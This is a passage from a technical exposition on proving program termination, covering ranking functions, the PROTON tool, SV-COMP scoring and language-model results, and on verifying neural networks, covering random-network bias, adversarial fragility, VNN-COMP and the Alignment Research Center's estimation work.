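This problem is harder than halting on a blank tape. If memory is unlimited, no algorithm could solve it for every program, even if it had the correct answer to every halting question. But C variables have a fixed size. A program that uses only three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, or about 8 × 10²⁸, so a tool could in principle follow every run until it stops or repeats a state. That would take far too long, so termination provers look for short arguments instead.

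### Proving that a loop stops

Take this loop:

```
while (x < y) {
  x = x + 1;
}
```

The difference y − x is a positive whole number at the start of every pass and falls by one each time, so the loop must stop. An expression that proves termination in this way is called a ranking function.

A tool can find this one by algebra:

1. Start with the template ax + by + c, where a, b and c are unknown.
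2. Each pass adds 1 to x, which changes the expression by a. It must fall by at least one, so a is at most −1.
3. The expression must not be negative while x is less than y. The choice a = −1, b = 1, c = 0 meets both conditions and gives y − x.

Some loops need a different template:

```
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
  if (input()) { y = y - 1; }
  else { x = x - 1; y = input(); }
}
```

If y can be arbitrarily large, no weighted sum of x and y falls on every pass. The weight of y would have to be positive for the sum to fall in the first branch, but then a large new y in the second branch would raise it. The pair (x, y) does fall in dictionary order. For example, (3, 1) may be followed by (2, 1000000), but x can fall only finitely many times, and y can fall only finitely many times between those falls. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) lists linear expressions, dictionary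 orders and combinations of several phases as the usual templates.

### Proving that a loop runs forever

A failed search for a ranking function doesn't show that a loop is endless, so tools need a separate method for proving non-termination. Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues (2024), in *PROTON*, illustrate theirs with a program like this one:

```
i = input();
while (i < 10) {
  if (i != 3) { i = i + 1; }
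}
```

If the input is 3 or less, i rises to 3 and stays there. The value 3 is a recurrent state, meaning a run can reach it, the loop continues from it, and another pass returns to it.

A loop can run forever without returning to the same values. For example, a loop that starts with x at 1 and doubles it while x is positive never repeats a value if integers can be of any size. A recurrent set covers this case. It is a set of states that a run can reach, where the loop always continues and some next pass leads back into the set. In this example, the positive numbers form a recurrent set. Several of the deciders for five-state Turing machines used the same idea.

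The PROTON tool looks for single recurrent states. It adds code to each loop to save the variables' values on some pass and check whether they recur later. It then gives the program to CBMC, which unrolls loops a limited number of times and searches for inputs that produce a recurrence. The 2024 version unrolled loops up to 1,000 times and spent two minutes on the search.

These limits are one reason for an "unknown" answer. In one test program, the first recurrent state comes after 2³² passes, or about 4.3 billion. PROTON also skipped loops that modify arrays, because it would have had to save every element, and it could not handle recursive functions. ESBMC, another verification tool, reports "unknown" if its tests are still inconclusive at the largest number of passes it tries. For provers that use ranking functions, the right expression may not fit any of the templates.

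PROTON's "terminates" answers are less reliable than its proofs of non-termination. To produce them, it reuses a method that *VeriFuzz 1.4* (Metta, Yeduru and colleagues, 2023) describes as unsound but high-confidence. The method first tries to prove that every loop ends within a small number of passes, whatever the input. If that fails, it guesses a small range of inputs and checks only those, allowing up to about 100,000 passes. If the program stops on all of them, the tool answers "terminates" for all inputs. In 2023 this method gave a wrong answer for a program that stopped on every input in the guessed range but not on some inputs outside it.

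### The termination category of SV-COMP

SV-COMP is an annual competition for software verification tools. Each task in its termination category has a C program and an expected answer to whether the program stops on every input. Some programs are small examples that test a particular technique, and others come from real software. Tools have 15 minutes of processor time for each task.

Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the scoring rules, which penalise wrong answers heavily:

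| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a confirmed witness | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", without a confirmed witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

A witness is a machine-readable description of an endless run, which a separate program called a validator tries to confirm. "Terminates" answers need no confirmed witness. Under these rules, a tool gains on average from answering "terminates" only if the answer has more than a 16/17 chance (about 94 per cent) of being right. The same threshold applies to "does not terminate" if a validator is certain to confirm the witness.

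The total score gives equal weight to four groups of tasks, however many tasks each contains. In 2025 a tool that always answered "terminates" would have been right on about two thirds of the tasks but would have scored about −15,000.

PROTON won the category in 2025 and 2026. The table shows how many tasks the three best tools left unsolved, including tasks they answered correctly but without a confirmed witness. The 2025 figures come from *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025).

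| Tool | Unsolved in 2025, of 2,328 tasks | Unsolved in 2026, of 2,146 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 386 (17%) | 366 (17%) |
| UAutomizer | 661 (28%) | 588 (27%) |
| AProVE | 1,322 (57%) | 1,135 (53%) |

Of PROTON's 366 unsolved tasks in 2026, 162 had a right answer without a confirmed witness, 203 (about 9 per cent of all tasks) had no answer, and one was wrongly reported as non-terminating. None of the three tools wrongly answered "terminates" that year, so PROTON's unsound method made no mistakes on these programs.

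The ranking depends on which programs the competition includes. SV-COMP (2026) also lists results for 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, which count towards a different category. UAutomizer scored 201 of 257 points on the driver tasks, and PROTON scored 37. On 32 tasks from uthash, a library for storing and looking up data, PROTON scored 54 of 64 points and UAutomizer scored 0.

### Language models on the same tasks

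In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (January 2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 tasks from 2025. According to the expected answers, 65.6 per cent of the programs terminate. The programs average about 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the longest has almost 97,000.

Every model received the same instructions, with two worked examples and a warning that wrong answers would lose points. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a witness. Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. The first used a single answer picked at random. The second, consensus voting, used ten answers and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed.

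| Model | Score, single answer | Score, consensus voting | Correct non-termination verdicts with an accepted witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

With consensus voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between PROTON (3,685) and UAutomizer (3,334), out of a maximum of 4,079. The models did not enter the competition and ran under different computing limits.

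Voting raised the scores by removing unreliable answers. Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points, although voting made its result "unknown" for 23 per cent of the programs. GPT-5 gained only 309 because its answers for the same program rarely differed.

The low share of accepted witnesses lowered the models' scores only slightly. The maximum score and the scoring rules imply that correct "terminates" verdicts were worth up to 3,502 points. A tool that recognised every terminating program and answered "unknown" for every non-terminating one would therefore have scored almost as much as GPT-5.

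Most of the rejected witnesses were in the right format but did not describe a valid endless run of the program. By comparison, validators confirmed witnesses for 501 (80 per cent) of the 627 programs that PROTON correctly identified as non-terminating in 2024. Sultan and colleagues used only one validator, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so the models' figures might have been somewhat higher in the competition.

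The models did better when they could describe the problem more simply. For 40 short non-terminating programs, Sultan and colleagues asked the models for a formula describing exactly the inputs that make the program run forever. One program takes two inputs, x and y, and loops while y is positive. If x is negative, each pass sets y to −x − 1; otherwise, it lowers y by one. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop ends, but if x is −2, y becomes 1 on every pass and the loop never ends. CWM found the right formula, "x < −1 and y > 0".

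Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right formula on 87 per cent of its attempts, compared with 80 per cent for witnesses on the same programs. Its rate for formulas was 77 per cent on 40 harder programs with products and squares. People had worked out the correct formulas in advance, and a theorem prover checked whether the model's formulas were equivalent to them. This is a good test of understanding, but a formula by itself does not prove that the program runs forever.

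All the models scored lower on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly judged to terminate averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly judged to terminate. GPT-5 failed on about 15 per cent of the multi-threaded programs, in which several sequences of instructions run at once, but on almost none of those that test simple loops, arrays or recursion.

The tasks and their answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues consider memorisation an unlikely explanation, partly because performance fell as programs got longer and partly because the models could answer in a new format. The first point is weak evidence, since long programs are also harder to memorise. The researchers also found that renaming variables and functions made no difference on a separate set of Python programs. *CWM* (2025), which introduced the model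 of that name, had already reported success rates of about 94 per cent for CWM and Qwen3 on termination problems translated from C to Python.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores probably understate what language models can now do. Recent AI-generated proofs for small Turing machines suggest that the gap between verdicts and proofs may also have narrowed.

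### Right answers, proofs and future programs

A high score on these tasks shows that a system's answers are usually right. But when GPT-5 answers "terminates" for a particular program, the answer is still like one from a coarse algorithm, because the user can't tell from it whether that program is an exception. The same is true of PROTON's answer when it has checked only a guessed range of inputs.

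A proof that a separate tool has checked is reliable even if the model that proposed it scores poorly on other programs. For example, if a model proposes y − x as a ranking function for the first loop above, the checker only needs to confirm that it is positive at the start of each pass and decreases with every pass. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* describes a system called RAIN-FALL that works this way. A language model proposes a ranking function, a verifier checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails.

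Separate checking is useful for conventional tools too. PROTON's method for detecting non-termination is sound, but a bug in the 2024 version left one pointer out of the saved values, and the tool reported a terminating program as non-terminating. SV-COMP introduced a format for termination witnesses in 2026, but only as a demonstration that did not affect the scores, so a tool can still win without proving most of its "terminates" answers.

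We can't estimate what share of future programs a tool will handle from a high score or a set of proofs. We would need a fair sample of those programs, and SV-COMP's tasks are not one. Anyone can contribute a task, but many come from researchers who build verification tools. Each task also needs an expected answer, which excludes programs whose termination is unknown, including some of the hardest.

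Developers also see most of the tasks in advance. During a training phase, they can repeatedly submit new versions of their tools, look at the results and fix problems. The organisers stop changing the tasks only about two weeks before this phase ends. The method that PROTON reuses also used a model trained on a small part of the SV-COMP collection to choose its input ranges. Success on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence about new programs than success on unseen tasks would be.

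Related programs can also distort the percentages. About 26 per cent of the 2025 tasks are in a group called product lines, which are variants of the same software with different features switched on. GPT-5 failed on only 1.3 per cent of them. A tool that can handle one variant may well handle many others, so this group provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Rybalov's clones are similar, in that an answer for one applies to all of them.

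Sultan and colleagues argue that SV-COMP is closer to naturally occurring problems than many benchmarks for other kinds of reasoning, because many people contributed to it. They also say the real test would be to use the models on working codebases, where new programs keep arriving. Beyer and Strejček describe adding more industrial tasks as a long-term goal of the competition.

### Why human-written code may be easier

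Most code that people write probably has a termination proof, because a programmer who writes a loop usually has some idea of why it will end. A counter approaches a limit, a list gets shorter, or a search has fewer places left to look. Each of these is an informal ranking function. Testing also removes many programs that hang. The programs that remain are therefore not a random sample, and results about random programs may apply poorly to them.

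The programmer's argument can still be wrong, or rely on something outside the loop. In 2022 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a possible infinite loop in a function that computes square roots in modular arithmetic. The function worked properly when the modulus was prime, but an attacker could supply one that was not. Tests with ordinary inputs would be unlikely to reveal such a problem. Other loops wait for a network reply or another thread, so their code alone isn't enough to show that they end.

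People can also write very short programs whose termination nobody knows how to decide. This one uses integers of unlimited size, and n / 2 drops any fraction:

```
n = 8;
a = 0;
while (a >= 0) {
  if (n % 2 == 0) { a = a + 2; }
  else { a = a - 1; }
  n = n + n / 2;
}
```

The program takes no input and has only two variables, n and a. It halts exactly if Antihydra, the unsolved six-state Turing machine, halts, because n runs through the same sequence of numbers and a holds the same tally. No one has found a ranking function that proves the program terminates or a recurrent set that proves it doesn't.

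In standard C, n would no longer fit in a 64-bit integer after about 100 passes, so a faithful version needs a library for large numbers. Someone also chose this program because it is hard, and few programmers would put such a loop in working software. The example shows that short, human-written programs can be very hard to analyse, but not that such programs are common.

Programmers can often avoid the problem by limiting the number of passes. The limit minus the number of passes so far is then a ranking function, provided that each pass ends. With a limit of a million passes, even the loop above is certain to stop, although this doesn't show whether the original loop would stop.

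## Trained neural networks compared with random ones

Programmers usually have some reason to expect that a loop will stop. A verifier can't rely on such a reason for a neural network, because nobody writes its inner workings. Training produces them by starting from random numbers and repeatedly making small adjustments. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about almost all random networks, but whether we can learn anything about a trained network from those proofs depends on how far training has moved the numbers from their starting values.

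A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a feedforward network, the input passes through a fixed series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by its own weight and adds up the results. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Random initialization sets the weights before training, usually by drawing each one from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. Training then changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

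### A decidable problem that can take too long

Verifying a network means proving that no input in some range produces a forbidden output. For a fixed feedforward ReLU network, an algorithm can always determine whether this is true. Each unit is either on and passes on its sum, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and we can use linear programming to check whether any input in the range gives a forbidden output. With u units there are at most 2ᵘ cases to check.

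That can still be far too many cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, which allows up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so it probably has no algorithm that is fast for every network. We can see why by building a network from a 3-SAT problem, which is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

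1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For the condition above, add a unit that computes ReLU(y − x − z). If all inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise.
3. For each variable x, also add x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.
4. Let the output be the total. Some input makes it zero exactly if some assignment of truth values meets every condition.

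In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) lists stronger negative results for other designs, including undecidability for networks that can simulate any Turing machine, and notes that all of these are worst-case results. For feedforward networks, the question about typical cases is therefore how long an answer takes.

### Random networks favour simple functions

A network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output computes one of about 3 × 10³⁸ functions, since it must give an answer for each of 128 possible input combinations. If random weights made all these functions equally likely, 10,000 random networks would almost certainly compute 10,000 different ones. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) reported in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that random weights produce some functions far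 more often than others. Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* with 10,000 networks that had two layers of 40 ReLU units, and more than 1,000 of them computed the same function.

Part of the bias is present even in a single unit that answers "yes" when its weighted sum is positive. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard et al., 2019) proves that if such a unit has n binary inputs and random weights, the number of input combinations that get a "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 2, the input (0, 0) always gets a "no" because its sum is zero. If both weights are negative, no combination gets a "yes", and if both are positive, three do. If the signs differ, two get a "yes" when the positive weight is larger in magnitude, and one does otherwise.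 Each of these four counts has probability one quarter.

A random unit with seven inputs has a 1/128 probability of always answering "no". If all functions were equally likely, that probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023) reports that random ReLU networks are also more likely to compute functions whose table of answers compresses well. Even among functions with as many "yes" as "no" answers, they are more likely to compute regular ones, such as those whose answers alternate.

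Yang and Salman dispute that this is a property of neural networks in general. When they replaced the ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function that takes both positive and negative values, the bias faded as they increased the size of the random weights. At one setting, all 10,000 networks computed different functions.

A later theorem explains much of the disagreement. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study very wide networks whose weights are scaled to keep signals from growing or fading between layers. They show that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases, as they would be for a random function, if and only if the nonlinear activation function has an average of zero over Gaussian inputs. S-shaped functions that are symmetric about zero meet this condition, but the ReLU doesn't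 because its output is never negative.

We can follow the effect from layer to layer. If the signals for two inputs have correlation ρ, then after a wide layer of ReLU units they have correlation

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π.

The correlation ρ between two unrelated inputs starts at 0 and rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.68 after four and 0.87 after ten. At that point the network's outputs for the two inputs have the same sign about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random function. Subtracting about 0.4 from the output of every ReLU unit, so that its average is zero, removes this effect.

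Teney and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from experiments in *Neural Redshift*. Random networks favour some functions over others, but which ones they favour depends on components such as ReLU units, and designs without those components can favour complex functions. So even for random networks, what counts as "typical" depends on the kind of unit they use.

The bias also falls short of what the Li–Vitányi theorem about simple inputs requires, which is that every simple object has a large weight. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma and colleagues (2018) proved that random ReLU networks are insensitive to large changes in their inputs, which makes their functions simple by several measures, but they point out that not every simple function is likely. For example, the function that reports whether a string has an odd number of 1s can be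 described in one line, but a random ReLU network will almost never compute it because changing any single bit changes the answer.

### How training leaves the random population

Trained networks are extremely rare among random ones. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes. If its answers were independent guesses, the chance that random weights would label 1,000 pictures correctly would be one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Simplicity bias changes that figure, but giving most pictures the same label doesn't help when the ten classes are equally common. A theorem that holds for all but one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ random networks could therefore be false for every network anyone has trained on such a task. Normalized programs are likewise too rare among ordinary Turing machines to affect a result about almost all tables.

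We could instead ask about a smaller population, the random networks that fit the training examples. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that training finds with the ones that random weights would be most likely to produce among those that fit the data. The two mostly agreed on small image tasks, which is some evidence that training picks fairly typical members of this population. But we can't sample from the population directly when only one random network in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ belongs to it, and theorems about Gaussian weights no longer apply once we keep only the networks that fit the examples. Researchers also dispute how much the random starting point explains, since most explanations of why trained networks tend toward simple functions rely on the training procedure itself.

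Trained weights also differ measurably from random ones. A large square matrix of random weights at the usual scale for ReLU networks stretches no vector by more than about 2.8 times. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) examined the corresponding stretching factors in trained networks. In small or older networks, most of the factors still looked random, but a few were large and separate from the rest. In larger image networks, there was no clear boundary between the large factors and the rest, and the factors had a long tail that random matrices of this kind don't have.

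These differences can be almost invisible in the individual weights. For example, a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units might have random weights with a typical size of 0.014. Suppose every weight is changed by 0.0001, up or down, with the signs arranged so that the changes reinforce one another for one particular input pattern. Each change is less than 1 per cent of the typical weight, and a histogram of the weights would look the same. But the layer's response to that pattern, in one chosen direction, is now about 70 times what chance would produce. Training coordinates its changes across many weights, so a network can look random by simple statistical tests and still behave very differently from a random one.

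### Almost every random network is fragile

Some theorems about typical networks are bad news for safety. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to change the network's answer. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved that almost all random ReLU networks have such examples near almost every input, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed most of the restriction on the widths.

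The reason is geometric. The network takes a vector x of d inputs and produces a single output f(x), whose sign is its answer. We scale x to have length √d, and we scale the weights so that |f(x)| is typically about 1.

1. The gradient g is the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. For a random network at this scale, the length is about 1.
2. A ReLU network without added constants satisfies f(x) = g · x. If x and g pointed the same way, this product would be √d. It is only about 1, so x is almost perpendicular to g.
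3. Moving the input a distance of 2 along g, in whichever direction brings the output towards zero, changes the output by about 2. That is enough to flip its sign for about 95 per cent of inputs.

With 10,000 inputs, x has length 100, so changing it by 2 per cent is enough. A step of the same length in a random direction changes the output by only about 0.02. Step 3 assumes that few units switch on or off as x changes, and most of the work in the papers goes into proving this.

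The same networks can therefore be very robust to random noise and very fragile to changes chosen by an attacker. De Palma and colleagues proved that if we flip bits of an n-bit string at random, we must on average flip a fixed share of them before the answer changes. For chosen flips they proved only a lower bound, that the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits away, or about 13 bits out of 10,000. The true distance could be larger, so this doesn't prove that the networks are fragile, but the geometric argument suggests that it isn't much larger, since flipping a few dozen of the most influential bits should typically be enough to change the answer.

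These results make it easy to check whether a random network is robust. It almost never is, and one step along the gradient is usually enough to prove this. A verifier that only took this step would settle the question for almost all random networks, much as the crash algorithm settles halting for almost all one-way Turing machines by finding that they fall off the tape. It would not help with a network trained to resist such attacks.

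### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can make a network harder or easier to verify. A ReLU unit is stable over a range of inputs if it is on for all of them or off for all of them. Only unstable units require a verifier to consider both cases. Ten unstable units give at most 1,024 combinations, and 100 give up to about 10³⁰.

In a random network, nearly all the units in the first layer can be unstable even when the permitted changes are small. For example, an image of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. At the usual scale for random weights, a unit's sum for an unaltered image is typically about 0.5 above or below zero. Changing every pixel by up to 0.1 can move that sum by about 3 in either direction, so almost any unit can switch.

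In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) changed the training to avoid this. They pushed many weights to exactly zero, which limits how far a unit's sum can move, and added a penalty for unstable units. The table shows their results for the digit images with changes of up to 0.1.

| Training method | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
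|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial examples | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 82% | 22 seconds |
| Also removing small weights and nearly stable units | 92% | 6.4 seconds |
| Also penalising unstable units | 94% | 0.5 seconds |

All four networks classified about 99 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the 6,000-fold difference in verification time. The share in the first row is low mostly because the verifier ran out of time, so it doesn't show that 81 per cent of the images had adversarial examples. The typical time needed to verify a trained network depends on how it was trained.

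Verification cost isn't even a property of the function that a network computes. Suppose a unit is always on, so that it simply passes on its sum z. Choose a number t in the middle of the range of z. We can then replace the unit with

t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z),

which always equals z. The network behaves exactly as before, but there are now two unstable units in place of a stable one. Fifty such replacements create 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, for a verifier that doesn't recognise the trick. Rybalov's clones add code that leaves a program exactly as hard as it was, whereas this padding makes an easy network hard for existing tools.

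Networks altered in this way form one of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest published results. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so answering raises its expected score only if its probability of being right is above 15/16. This threshold is close to the one in SV-COMP's termination category. Seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, which ranged from aircraft collision avoidance to image classification and language processing. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

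α,β-CROWN works by computing limits on what each unit can output, layer by layer. If the limits on the final output exclude every forbidden value, it has a proof. If not, it picks an unstable unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and recomputes tighter limits for both. New techniques in the 2025 version discard parts of cases that cannot contain a counterexample, and for one family of networks that control physical systems, this more than halved the running time.

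On each benchmark, the organisers give the best tool 100 points and scale the other tools' scores accordingly, so a score doesn't show what share of networks a tool can verify. A tool that solved five tasks out of 100 would get full marks if no other tool solved more. The people who propose a benchmark also choose its time limits, and a benchmark enters the main ranking only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The competition shows which tools are ahead and that they can handle some trained networks of practical interest, but its networks, like SV-COMP's programs, are not a random sample.

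### Estimating a random network's output without running it

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has been trying to predict what a network does on average by analysing its weights. The usual method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Center conjectured that for every kind of network, some method that uses the weights does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

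For a random network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), we can calculate the average output from a short formula, without running the network. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. The sum in hidden unit j is then also Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation sⱼ equal to the length of the unit's weight vector. The average of its ReLU output is sⱼ/√(2π). If the output layer gives this unit the weight vⱼ, the network's average output is exactly the sum of vⱼsⱼ/√(2π) over all hidden units.

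With more layers, the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, deal with this by passing a summary of the distribution from layer to layer, in the form of numbers called cumulants. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.) First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in a layer, but each additional order requires about n times as much computing.

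Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the best version of their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers units that apply polynomials, while the experiments used ReLU units. With 256 units per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight, tracking fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The savings are in arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

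The method does best on rare events. Wu and colleagues altered networks to output 1 when a certain sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was the probability of the sum exceeding 3. Sampling 5,695 inputs can't usefully estimate the probability of an event much rarer than one in 5,695, because the sample will probably contain no examples of it. With a similar amount of computing, the method estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error of under 30 per cent.

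These guarantees hold on average over random weights, so they resemble those of a coarse algorithm. The method always returns a number, but for a few networks that number may be far off without any warning. Sampling is less prone to this error, since its accuracy depends only on how much the output varies between inputs, not on how the weights were chosen.

### Moving the method to trained networks

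Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as soon as the weights are no longer random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives the likely reason. The method keeps the low-order cumulants because the others are small in a random network. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track.

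Even very small trained networks are difficult to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, including several that have learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step.

| Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Estimating accuracy from the weights |
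|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No method yet matches sampling |

The smallest network has two hidden units, and an idealised version of it is simple enough to work through by hand. After the network reads the numbers a and b, one unit holds b − a and the other holds a − b, with any negative value replaced by zero. For the list (3, 5), the units hold 2 and 0, and the network outputs the first position as that of the second-largest number. The trained weights differ slightly from the ideal ones, which causes the rare errors, and the researchers could calculate the error rate almost exactly from the trained values.

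In the network with 432 weights, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others store the maximum with one number left out. Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections that they couldn't interpret. They write that an estimate as good as one from sampling would be a major research breakthrough for this network.

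The random network on which the cumulant method easily beat sampling has four hidden layers of 256 units and 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the trained network on which the researchers still fail. But the trained network is recurrent and the random one is feedforward, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difficulty comes from training and how much from reusing the same weights. The center expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feedforward ones, because using the same weights repeatedly lets complicated structure build up. Recurrent networks can imitate any Turing machine if they run for long enough with unlimited precision.

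Researchers have made some progress in simpler cases. *Competing with sampling* reports partial success with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and whose training changes only the final layer of weights. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about trained networks, reports that methods using a network's weights and internal signals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did.

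The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) suggests changing the population by treating a trained network's unusual weights as a typical draw from some other distribution. Such a distribution always exists. For instance, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules and the training method, plus some random numbers, determines all its weights. AlphaZero is by definition a random member of the population that this program produces. It is hard to prove anything about that population with less work than running the program, and the essay concedes that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

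Finished weights can also reveal only so much. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network that behaves differently on inputs they choose but that no efficient test can distinguish from an ordinary one. The center therefore plans to record structure as it appears during training, which requires access to the entire training process.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, says it is very likely that all regular behaviour of computations has a good explanation. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding an explanation is much harder than finding the behaviour. He gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

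### The no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that explanations exist goes back to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

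A reversible circuit C that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and for a random circuit each has a chance of about 1/2ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If these events were independent, a random circuit would have property P with probability about e^(−2ⁿ), which is roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

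Some circuits do have the property, for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns a string ending in zeros into one ending in ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind, and that it is short enough to write down. More exactly, there is a verifier, running in polynomial time, that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation and has two features:

1. For every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
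2. For at least 99 per cent of random circuits, no explanation does.

An earlier version, which concerned circuits with a single output bit and the property of always outputting 1, turned out to be trivial. A verifier could test a circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s, without needing an explanation. The property also wasn't surprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant. Random ReLU networks show a milder form of the same tendency.

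If we replaced 99 per cent with 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. The actual conjecture is much weaker because the verifier may make mistakes on rare circuits. Nobody has proved or refuted it, and the center suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics may not be enough to prove it.

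Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks. The unlikely property is that no input from some large set makes all the network's outputs negative at once. They need networks that behave like random functions, so they looked for the condition on a unit's average output. Ordinary ReLU networks fail it, so their version covers networks with tanh units or shifted ReLU units. For most kinds of unit, the width must also grow exponentially with the number of layers for the outputs to be nearly independent, and real networks are nowhere near that wide.

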